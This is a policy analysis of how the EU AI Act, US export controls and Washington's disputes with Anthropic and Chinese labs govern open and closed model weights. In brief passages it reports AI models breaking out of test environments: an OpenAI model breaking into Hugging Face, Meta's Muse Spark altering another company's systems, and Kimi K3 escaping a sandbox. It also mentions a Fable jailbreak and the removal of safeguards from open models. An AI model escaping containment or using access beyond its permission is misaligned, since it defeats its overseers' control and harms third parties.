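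The threshold has two weaknesses. The Act defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the best models of the day, so a model could leave the strict category because other models had improved, even though it could still help somebody make a pathogen. The calculation also leaves out the computing used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on another's output. A distilled model might inherit dangerous abilities but stay below the 10²⁵ threshold, and the Commission would have to notice and designate it.

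### Duties that outlast control

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties, which apply throughout the model's life. The Commission says that life starts with the main training run. The duties continue after release, but an open-weight developer can then do only some of the required work.

| Duty | What the developer can do once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | Continue testing its own copy |
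| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Reassess them and publish a safer version, but not alter or recall existing copies |
| Track and report serious incidents | Report those it hears about |
| Protect the model and its hardware from intruders | Protect its own computers and unreleased versions; the published weights need no thief |

The Act does not make it illegal to publish the weights of models in this category, although a strict reading of a duty to keep reducing risk could. The Commission asks for measures proportionate to the risk, and the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, steers open developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users, as Özcan and colleagues explain. The developer of an open model must therefore do before release the work that a closed developer can spread over years, and it should assess risk on the assumption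 that it will never be able to fix anything afterwards.

People who modify an open model seldom take over these duties. The Commission treats them as providers only if they use more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than that, so the altered copy usually has no new provider. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications, which suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

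### Where research ends and release begins

The Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development on any other model before the developer places it on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer places a model on the market by first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges for the model. The Commission's examples of this include uploading weights to a public repository.

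A company that posts weights "for research" will therefore struggle to claim the exclusion. A university laboratory has a better case, because sharing a model with other scientists may not be a commercial activity. The Commission appears sympathetic, as it raised its threshold to 10²³ from a lower figure in an earlier draft after deciding that the Act should not cover the kind of smaller models it had used as examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research.

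The Act does not cover papers about how to train a model, whereas the Dutch government demanded an export licence for the bird flu manuscript. The Act is nearly the reverse of the American policy on dangerous biology, which restricts experiments but mostly does not restrict publication. A scientist in Europe may train a hazardous model but takes on duties if they release it commercially.

That approach protects scientific freedom but leaves out some laboratory accidents. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was still testing it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a *New York Times* finding that it was unclear whether the Act covered the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. The Commission's view that a model's life begins with training supports applying the Act before release, and only the EU's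 courts can settle the conflict.

### An order to withdraw a model

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the Commission. Article 11 protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas, and Article 13 requires scientific research to be "free of constraint". The Charter also recognises the freedom to conduct a business. A developer in Europe therefore has less need than an American one to prove that weights are speech, since forbidding a company to distribute its product plainly limits its business. Which right applies still matters, because EU courts allow much more regulation of business than of expression.

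Under Article 52, any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. Suppose a European company publishes the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A month later the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, retrains a copy and finds that the retrained copy gives novices real help in making a pathogen. People have already downloaded the original 200,000 times. The Commission orders the company to withdraw the model, and the company asks the EU's General Court to annul the order.

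The order has a legal basis, because the Act lets the Commission demand a model's withdrawal. It probably also respects the essence of the company's rights, since the company can still publish its research and other models. In 2022 the General Court upheld a temporary ban on broadcasts by the Russian channel RT France partly because the channel could carry on with other work, such as research and interviews.

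The first of the four steps is easy to satisfy, because preventing an epidemic is plainly a legitimate aim. The second, suitability, is harder. The order cannot retrieve 200,000 copies, and other sites may keep offering the file. But a measure can pass this step without succeeding completely, and withdrawal would stop some people who would otherwise have found the model easily. The company's best reply would be that the Commission was inconsistent. If the Commission left an equally dangerous foreign model on the same website, the order would contribute little to public safety, and the court might doubt that safety was the real reason for it.

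At the third step, necessity, the company must identify a less restrictive measure that would work about as well. A warning to users would not work as well, because it would tell attackers which model to choose. Replacing the file with a version that lacks the dangerous knowledge might work, if the company could produce one quickly. The Commission could also let verified researchers keep using the original, which would preserve most of what Article 13 protects at little extra risk. An order without such an exception would be open to challenge as more restrictive than necessary.

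The remaining question is whether the order strikes a fair balance between its benefits and the harm it causes. If existing copies account for nine tenths of the danger and the order would halve the rest, it would remove only a twentieth of the total. Preventing a twentieth of a serious epidemic risk could still justify one company's loss and the disruption to hospitals and firms that had built on the model. EU courts let regulators act on serious health risks before the science is certain, provided that they have examined the available evidence thoroughly. The Commission should therefore win if it acted within weeks, tested the model properly and made exceptions for researchers, but lose if it waited a year, until similar models were widely available and withdrawal achieved almost nothing.

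By the same reasoning, the Commission's case would be strongest before publication, when an order could prevent all copying, but that is also when American law restricts government interference most strictly. EU procedure also favours the state. A company challenging the Commission has to sue, and the order stays in force unless the company persuades a judge to suspend it, whereas in *Freedman* the US Supreme Court required the censor to go to court.

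### The rules in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require changes and impose fines. A fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

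The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release, and open-weight developers cannot answer the question about monitoring well. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper training summaries. Chinese companies were among the recipients. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that the Commission has not named them and that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. The Commission has separately questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

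LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that two EU bodies, the Joint Research Centre and the cybersecurity agency ENISA, are testing Chinese open-weight models. The research centre runs them on its own secure computers and did not have to negotiate special access with the developers. Regulators thus find open models easier to inspect than closed ones, though harder to control.

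The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and signatories must still comply with the law. But the Commission will mainly check that signatories follow the Code, while other companies must show how they comply with the law and can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French open-weight developer Mistral have signed.

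A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 or later, but left the exemption for open models unchanged. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the package also added a ban, which has applied since 2 December, on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break this ban unintentionally if it is foreseeable that users could make such images without significant technical changes, and the safeguards are inadequate. A filter that users can quickly switch off may not count as adequate. Releasing a system under an open licence does not avoid the ban, because the Act's separate exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited ones, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) points out.

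### Too strict or too loose

Meta declined to sign the Code, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act, PPC Land reported in July 2025. Open developers have a fair complaint about uncertainty, because the law gives them continuing duties without saying how much they must do once they no longer control a released model. Small projects also need help to find out which rules apply to them. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face, opens with the words "Not legal advice", and a volunteer group may be unable to afford a lawyer.

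Others think open models escape regulation too easily. Özcan and colleagues warn of a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones get very little. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* notes that thousands of models with their safety measures deliberately removed are already free to download, and proposes that developers demonstrate safety before releasing models openly.

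The evidence also undermines the Act's assumption that open models are transparent enough. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, a document describing the model, but a quarter of the 500 had no specific safety information, and only 21 per cent had a policy on acceptable use. The more popular models were no better documented than the less popular ones. A company building on an open model may therefore lack the information that the exemption excuses the developer from providing.

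Restoring those documentation duties would help such companies, but it would do little to prevent catastrophic misuse. Below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act does not require developers to test even closed models for dangerous abilities. If an open model is more dangerous than a closed one of equal ability, as Tse and colleagues argue, a lower threshold for open models is the better remedy. The Commission can already achieve something similar by designating individual models as systemic risks, but it has few staff to find them. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a researcher's estimate that about 35 staff oversee the most powerful models and that the work needs more than 150.

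## US export controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026

The United States has no counterpart to Europe's AI Act. To control the most powerful models, American officials turned to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules on dual-use exports, which already covered encryption software and computer files for making guns. In January 2025 the department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some closed models, but abandoned it four months later. In June 2026 the department barred foreigners from using two models made by Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, and lifted the ban within three weeks.

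### The rule on closed weights

The Biden administration issued its rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the EAR. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also announced a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

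The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California had used in SB 1047. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these models' weights to any country, according to *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), a guide by the law firm King & Spalding. Under an exception, companies based in eighteen allied and partner countries could have received the weights without a licence if they stored them securely. Officials would normally have refused applications for anyone else. The control also covered weights that a foreign developer had trained abroad on chips subject to American export law.

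The rule exempted weights that anyone could download, however much computing had gone into them, and closed models less powerful than the best open one. No known open-weight model had passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations at the time, so the exemption had little effect at first. Each time a developer published a stronger open model, the closed models it surpassed would have become exempt too. The rule thus took account of marginal risk, since restricting a model's weights achieves little when a better model is free to download.

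The new control also left out open-weight models because of the published exclusion, the EAR's long-standing provision for information that is already public. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives this explanation. Commerce could have made an exception to the exclusion for weights, as it had for gun files, but it did not.

Under these controls, an American company that wanted to sell a copy of its closed weights to a firm in India would have needed a licence, which officials were inclined to refuse. If the company had posted the same weights on Hugging Face, the Indian firm could have downloaded them without permission. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that controls meant to slow China's AI development covered only a narrow class of models and did not restrict most open development.

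Developers could avoid the licence requirement by releasing a model openly, but closing this gap would have turned an export control into something close to a ban on open release. An article in Just Security argues that developers of open models would have had to check who their users were, which would have destroyed open access while doing little about foreign risks. In early 2025 the government could also count on companies' self-interest, because a company was unlikely to give away its best model just to avoid a licence. That would not have restrained a developer that already wanted to give its model away.

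The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. Commerce said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). No court had ruled on the control, and nothing replaced it on Commerce's list of controlled items.

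### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were closed models, so customers never received the weights. Fable was available to the public, and Mythos was its restricted counterpart. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, which prompted the administration to start work on new rules for AI and computer security.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to either model, and made no exception for Anthropic's employees. Green card holders did not count as foreign nationals. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'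 nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access.

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. BIS normally changes its controls by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. With an "is informed" letter, it privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, starting immediately. Commerce has often sent such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China. According to Just Security, the method is familiar but the breadth of this letter is unprecedented, since it covered nearly everyone who was not American. The letter was not public until Bloomberg published it four days later.

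The government never published its reasons. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Anthropic's account alongside that of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. He said the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

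Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, this revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. More than a hundred computer security leaders made a similar point in an open letter. If this argument about marginal risk was right, attackers could use another model, while defenders who had built their work around Fable suddenly lost it. The government reportedly did not plan to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if the danger was the ability. But without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the jailbreak went further than Anthropic said.

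Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council points out that the two sides negotiated these terms privately, so other developers cannot tell from them how to avoid a similar order.

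### Is using a model an export?

Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", even if nothing leaves the country. It counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If Anthropic lets a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco handle a controlled model's weights, it has probably exported them to Canada.

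A Canadian customer who asks Fable a question sees the answer but not the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this exchange as a release of the model. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. It has also classified cloud computing as a service that the EAR do not cover.

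The government's most promising reply is that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. Programmers can sometimes do this, yet the EAR expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. Access to software has therefore not counted as a release just because someone could extract the technology slowly and with difficulty.

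The comparison helps Anthropic, although distilling a chatbot may be more practical than reconstructing a large program. The order is also broader than the government's argument supports. Someone who distils a model needs far more answers than an ordinary customer, so Commerce could have asked Anthropic to limit or investigate heavy users, but its order also cut off foreigners who asked one question a week.

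Rozenshtein suggests another legal theory, in which the export is the model's answer. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing or using items they control. If software for cyberattacks is such an item, an answer that helps someone build it might be controlled technology, and Anthropic clearly releases that answer to the user. A licence requirement for particular dangerous answers would be much narrower than the June order. Under this theory, officials could defend a ban on all foreign use only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block those answers. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter named the models but not particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone make. The theory would also raise a more direct First Amendment question, since officials would be restricting text because of the information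 in it.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Congress has not enacted the bill. Rozenshtein infers from the vote that the House thought existing law did not clearly cover such use. The inference is reasonable, but one chamber's vote would not bind a judge interpreting the existing law.

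Even if remote use were an export, the letter's legal basis would be doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people connected with certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. A ban on Canadians and Germans does not obviously fall under that rule, and Commerce did not identify any military-intelligence use in the letter. Commerce also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section fits better because it does not depend on a list of hostile countries. But it still authorises only export controls, so the government would have to show that answering a question is an export.

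### The protections for published information

The published exclusion would be a weak defence for Anthropic because Fable was a closed model. People all over the world had been getting answers from Fable, but Anthropic had not disseminated the model itself. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the defence plausible, reasoning that the exclusion covers widely disseminated software.

A second protection, the Berman Amendment, prevents presidents from restricting "informational materials" under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which they use to impose economic sanctions. The amendment and the published exclusion both apply First Amendment values to trade law, so that people can exchange information across borders without first winning a constitutional case. The amendment is harder to remove because Congress wrote it into the statute.

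However, the Berman Amendment does not limit the EAR, which rest on a different statute. It does limit sanctions law, which covers online services more clearly and which the Treasury has already used to restrict some cloud services to Russia. Under the EAR, the government has trouble showing that an online service is an export at all. A developer who relies on the amendment could still find that officials had used the EAR instead.

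The amendment might apply more readily to open weights than to a chatbot. In sanctions law, the exception covers informational materials that already exist. A posted file of weights exists before a foreigner downloads it, whereas a chatbot writes its answer only after a user asks. A court would still have to decide whether weights are informational, a dispute much like the one over whether they are speech.

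### What the order means for open weights

Most of the doubts about the June order concern remote use, so they would not help a developer who wanted to publish weights. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. A company that posts them cannot argue that it is only providing a service.

Without reviving the 2025 rule, Commerce could send an "is informed" letter to a developer that had announced a release date. The developer would argue that posting weights for everyone publishes them, so the exclusion applies from that moment. Officials would answer that the weights were still private when the letter arrived, so the developer needed a licence to post them. The gun-file litigation did not resolve this point, and no court has considered it for weights.

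Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reach published weights only at certain chokepoints. An official who worries about a model therefore has a reason to act before its weights are uploaded. At that stage, barring foreign nationals from access would mean barring open release, since a public download page cannot check nationality any better than Anthropic could. The developer could object that this was a prior restraint, which would have been a much less natural objection for a customer who had lost a subscription service.

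### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the June order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

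Legion argued that even a temporary suspension would cause "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, because AI moves so fast that a company cannot recover what it loses in the meantime. Judges in earlier disputes had treated a delay in publishing as temporary and the release of dangerous information as permanent. Legion's complaint also argued that giving customers access to a hosted model is not a release, and that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

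No judge ruled on any of this, because Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Commerce never had to explain in court why using a model is an export, and it could still send another letter based on the same theory. As in the Bernstein and Fouchier disputes, officials gave way on the particular case but kept the power they had claimed.

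Anthropic had good reasons not to sue. Negotiation restored Fable in less than three weeks, whereas a lawsuit could have lasted months while customers moved to competitors. The company was already suing another part of the government, and during the shutdown it publicly thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership".

### The punishment of a critic

That other dispute began with Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded permission for all lawful uses. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth also barred companies in the defence supply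 chain from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unconnected with the government.

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that she ruled on three grounds, each sufficient on its own. The government had retaliated against protected speech, penalized Anthropic without first giving it notice and a hearing, and gone beyond the statute it relied on. Lin wrote that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic "for its 'arrogance' in criticizing the government" (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

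Lin acknowledged that judges owe the government deference on national security, but she compared its explanation with what officials had said and done at the time. The government's case rested on a four-page memo written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memo relied on the assumption that Anthropic could still access its models after delivering them, which the government later conceded was untrue. Lin also noted that officials were discussing sensitive work with Mythos while calling the company a threat, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

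The judge could decide the case partly because the government had not withdrawn its penalties, so there was still a dispute to rule on. The speech question was also much easier than it would be for model weights. Anthropic had criticised government policy in ordinary words, and the judge did not need a theory of what a model expresses to see that the First Amendment protected that criticism.

A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled differently on a parallel designation under another statute. It voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority saw no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the exclusion. The department had worked with Anthropic for years while the company spoke publicly about AI safety,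 and broke with it over a contract term.

The law Lin applied required a threat from an "adversary", while the one the appeals court applied covered the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant to target sabotage and deception. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her warning that a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk being called a national security threat.

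But Lin's and the appeals court's views of the government's motive are hard to reconcile, because both were considering the same dispute. Lin's finding is more persuasive for the penalties that extended to Anthropic's private business, since a department that only wants a different supplier does not need them. The appeals court's view is more plausible for the exclusion itself, because a military buyer has an ordinary reason to avoid software that may refuse an order. The appeals court's decision also carries more legal weight than Lin's, though it did not overturn her judgment.

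These rulings would be of limited use to a developer facing an export order. Anthropic might have argued that the June order was also retaliation, since Hegseth publicly celebrated it and it did not cover similar models. A developer that had never criticised the administration could not make that argument. Neither court considered how much power the government has over a model it sincerely believes is dangerous.

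### Voluntary review

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out compulsory control. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework by early August. Developers could ask whether a model under development counted as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they would choose with officials. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using secret tests of their hacking abilities. Nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or releasing AI models.

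On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

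The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events amount to licensing. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request. The center is a liberal think tank, but its political opponents can accept the argument without sharing its low opinion of the President. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written before OpenAI received its clearance, also describes the order as in practice an involuntary approval system.

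The comparison with a licence is largely right. OpenAI showed the government its model, limited the release as officials asked and opened it to the public after they agreed. But a licensing law would have set a standard for approval and a time limit for the decision, and provided a way to appeal. OpenAI could have refused, and the government might then have had to defend its reading of export law in court. The threat works partly because nobody has tested that reading, and a company with a model ready to sell has little reason to try.

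An article in Just Security argues that the administration needed a statute to create a mandatory system lawfully, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt to create one without it. An informal request is much harder to challenge. OpenAI agreed to one, and a customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have struggled to identify an order that a court could overturn.

### Secret standards

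The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle. She objects to the secrecy, noting that older export rules published their thresholds even when the government kept its assessment methods secret. An encryption company in the 1990s could check its key length against the 56-bit threshold, whereas an AI developer cannot look up the level of hacking ability that makes its model a covered one.

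Officials have some reason to keep the tests secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most. De Mooy proposes keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple measure of computing or capability so that developers know whether to expect a review. Publishing this measure would reveal little to an attacker and would make favouritism easier to detect, because outsiders could see when officials reviewed one company's model and ignored a similar one.

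Favouritism is a practical concern because early access is valuable. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but if the criteria are secret, even an honest official can't prove that it hasn't.

Even critics of the June order accept that the government may sometimes need to stop a release. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI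 Down*, complains that officials have no standard way to assess a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies when they find a problem. For Fable, a proportionate remedy might have been a deadline for fixing the jailbreak or a temporary limit on the tasks it affected.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, subject to public disclosure and court review. Such a power suits a hosted model, which its developer can switch off and later restore, as Anthropic did. For open weights, officials would have to use the power before release, and when it expired, either allow permanent publication or find a legal basis for a longer ban. For now, developers of open models may face less scrutiny than their closed competitors because the framework leaves out open weights, according to Tech Brew's *The White House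 sets open weights free*.

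## Chinese open-weight models between Washington and Beijing

The strongest open-weight models now come mainly from China, so an American official cannot restrict them with an informal request. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat every rival in a blind comparison of web coding, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Moonshot published the weights eleven days later. By then the Trump administration was discussing how to keep Americans from using such models. The Chinese government had allowed the release but was considering limits on future ones.

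### What Washington considered

Chinese models cost less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's and do many jobs well enough. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the makers of the coding tool Cursor built a model on a version of Kimi, according to a Reuters story that NDTV published as *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. China hawks feared that American businesses would come to depend on these models. Another complaint was about distillation, which officials regarded as theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP" (quoted in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026).

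On 20 July Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, described a renewed push for a ban on cybersecurity grounds. Officials were reportedly considering several measures:

- bans on particular models, which the White House preferred to a blanket ban, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*;
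- adding Moonshot to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist;
- an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which Lawfare mentioned along with possible sanctions;
- limits on government purchasing, combined with security warnings.

A blacklisting would probably have done less than the reports suggested. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of an Axios story, says it would block Americans from accessing a laboratory's technology without a licence. But the Entity List controls what people may export to a company, and someone who downloads Kimi is importing it. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American chips and might deter its American partners, but would not by itself make running the model illegal. Sanctions, by contrast, can forbid dealings in both directions, though the Berman Amendment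 might protect published weights as informational materials.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations opposed broad restrictions in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft published the letter, which is dated 24 July, and OpenAI and Google signed it later. Although the dispute was about Chinese models, the letter does not mention China.

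The signatories conceded that open weights carry real risks but opposed a ban, because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They added that relying on a few closed models leaves everyone exposed when one fails. They also defended distillation as a common technique and wanted narrower laws to deal with unlawful copying.

The signatories cited the history of open-source software, in which many programmers find and fix flaws, as evidence that openness improves safety. The comparison works for bugs in a model but works badly for dangerous abilities, because a model that can help someone culture a pathogen is not malfunctioning. Many signatories also stood to gain. The Decoder points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and that many others want to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic.

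Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but would not address the two dangers that worried him most. One was that an authoritarian government would have the world's most powerful AI. Such a government might train its best model in secret and give it only to its army. The other was misuse by attackers, who are unlikely to be the legitimate American businesses that a ban would cover.

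Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas vaccines and other defences take years to make and distribute. His argument is better than the letter's, at least for biology, because he compares what each side must do after getting the model.

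According to the *New York Times* reports, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Anthropic denied seeking to ban open-weight models as a category, which does not quite contradict the reports. It openly wanted measures against distillation, and it acknowledged that many of the companies responsible publish their weights. Penalties for those companies could keep particular Chinese models off the American market without a general ban. OpenAI's reported lobbying is harder to reconcile with its signature, although the letter left room for action against unlawful copying.

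### Should the government test open models?

*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the apparent exclusion of open weights from the federal review framework partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. MacCarthy agrees with them that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks open models should go through the same tests as closed ones.

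His best example is Muse Spark, a family of models from Meta. During a cybersecurity test of version 1.1, which was closed, a contractor's mistake let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. If the government has a good reason to examine version 1.1, that reason hardly disappears because the weights of version 1.2 will be public. Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's site.

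The exemption also gives developers a bad incentive. A company that expects problems in the review can avoid the review by publishing its weights, much as it could have avoided the 2025 licence requirement for closed weights.

A common objection to testing is that users can remove a model's safeguards, so an attacker will not use the version that passed the test. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning or distilling them. That reply is weak, because a company can refuse to fine-tune its closed model for a suspicious customer. A better reply is that testers can remove the safeguards themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measure what the model can do without them.

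Testing achieves little unless failing has consequences. MacCarthy accepts this and wants the government to outlaw dangerous models that fail their assessments. This would restrict American developers before publication and raise the same constitutional difficulties as a licence. A Chinese developer could publish a model without submitting it for testing, and American officials could then act only against people in their own jurisdiction who host or use it.

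### The case against restriction

EFF argued against the June order on Anthropic's closed models, but much of its reasoning applies to open ones. It compared limits on access to AI models with the encryption controls it had fought in the 1990s, and said that free expression depends on having such tools. It particularly distrusted export controls that officials impose without clear standards, because they are easy to abuse. EFF accepted that the cybersecurity risks might eventually justify limited rules, if those rules respond to real danger and burden the public no more than necessary. A ban on every Chinese open model would not meet those conditions, since most of them are not especially dangerous, but a ban on one model that had failed a published test might.

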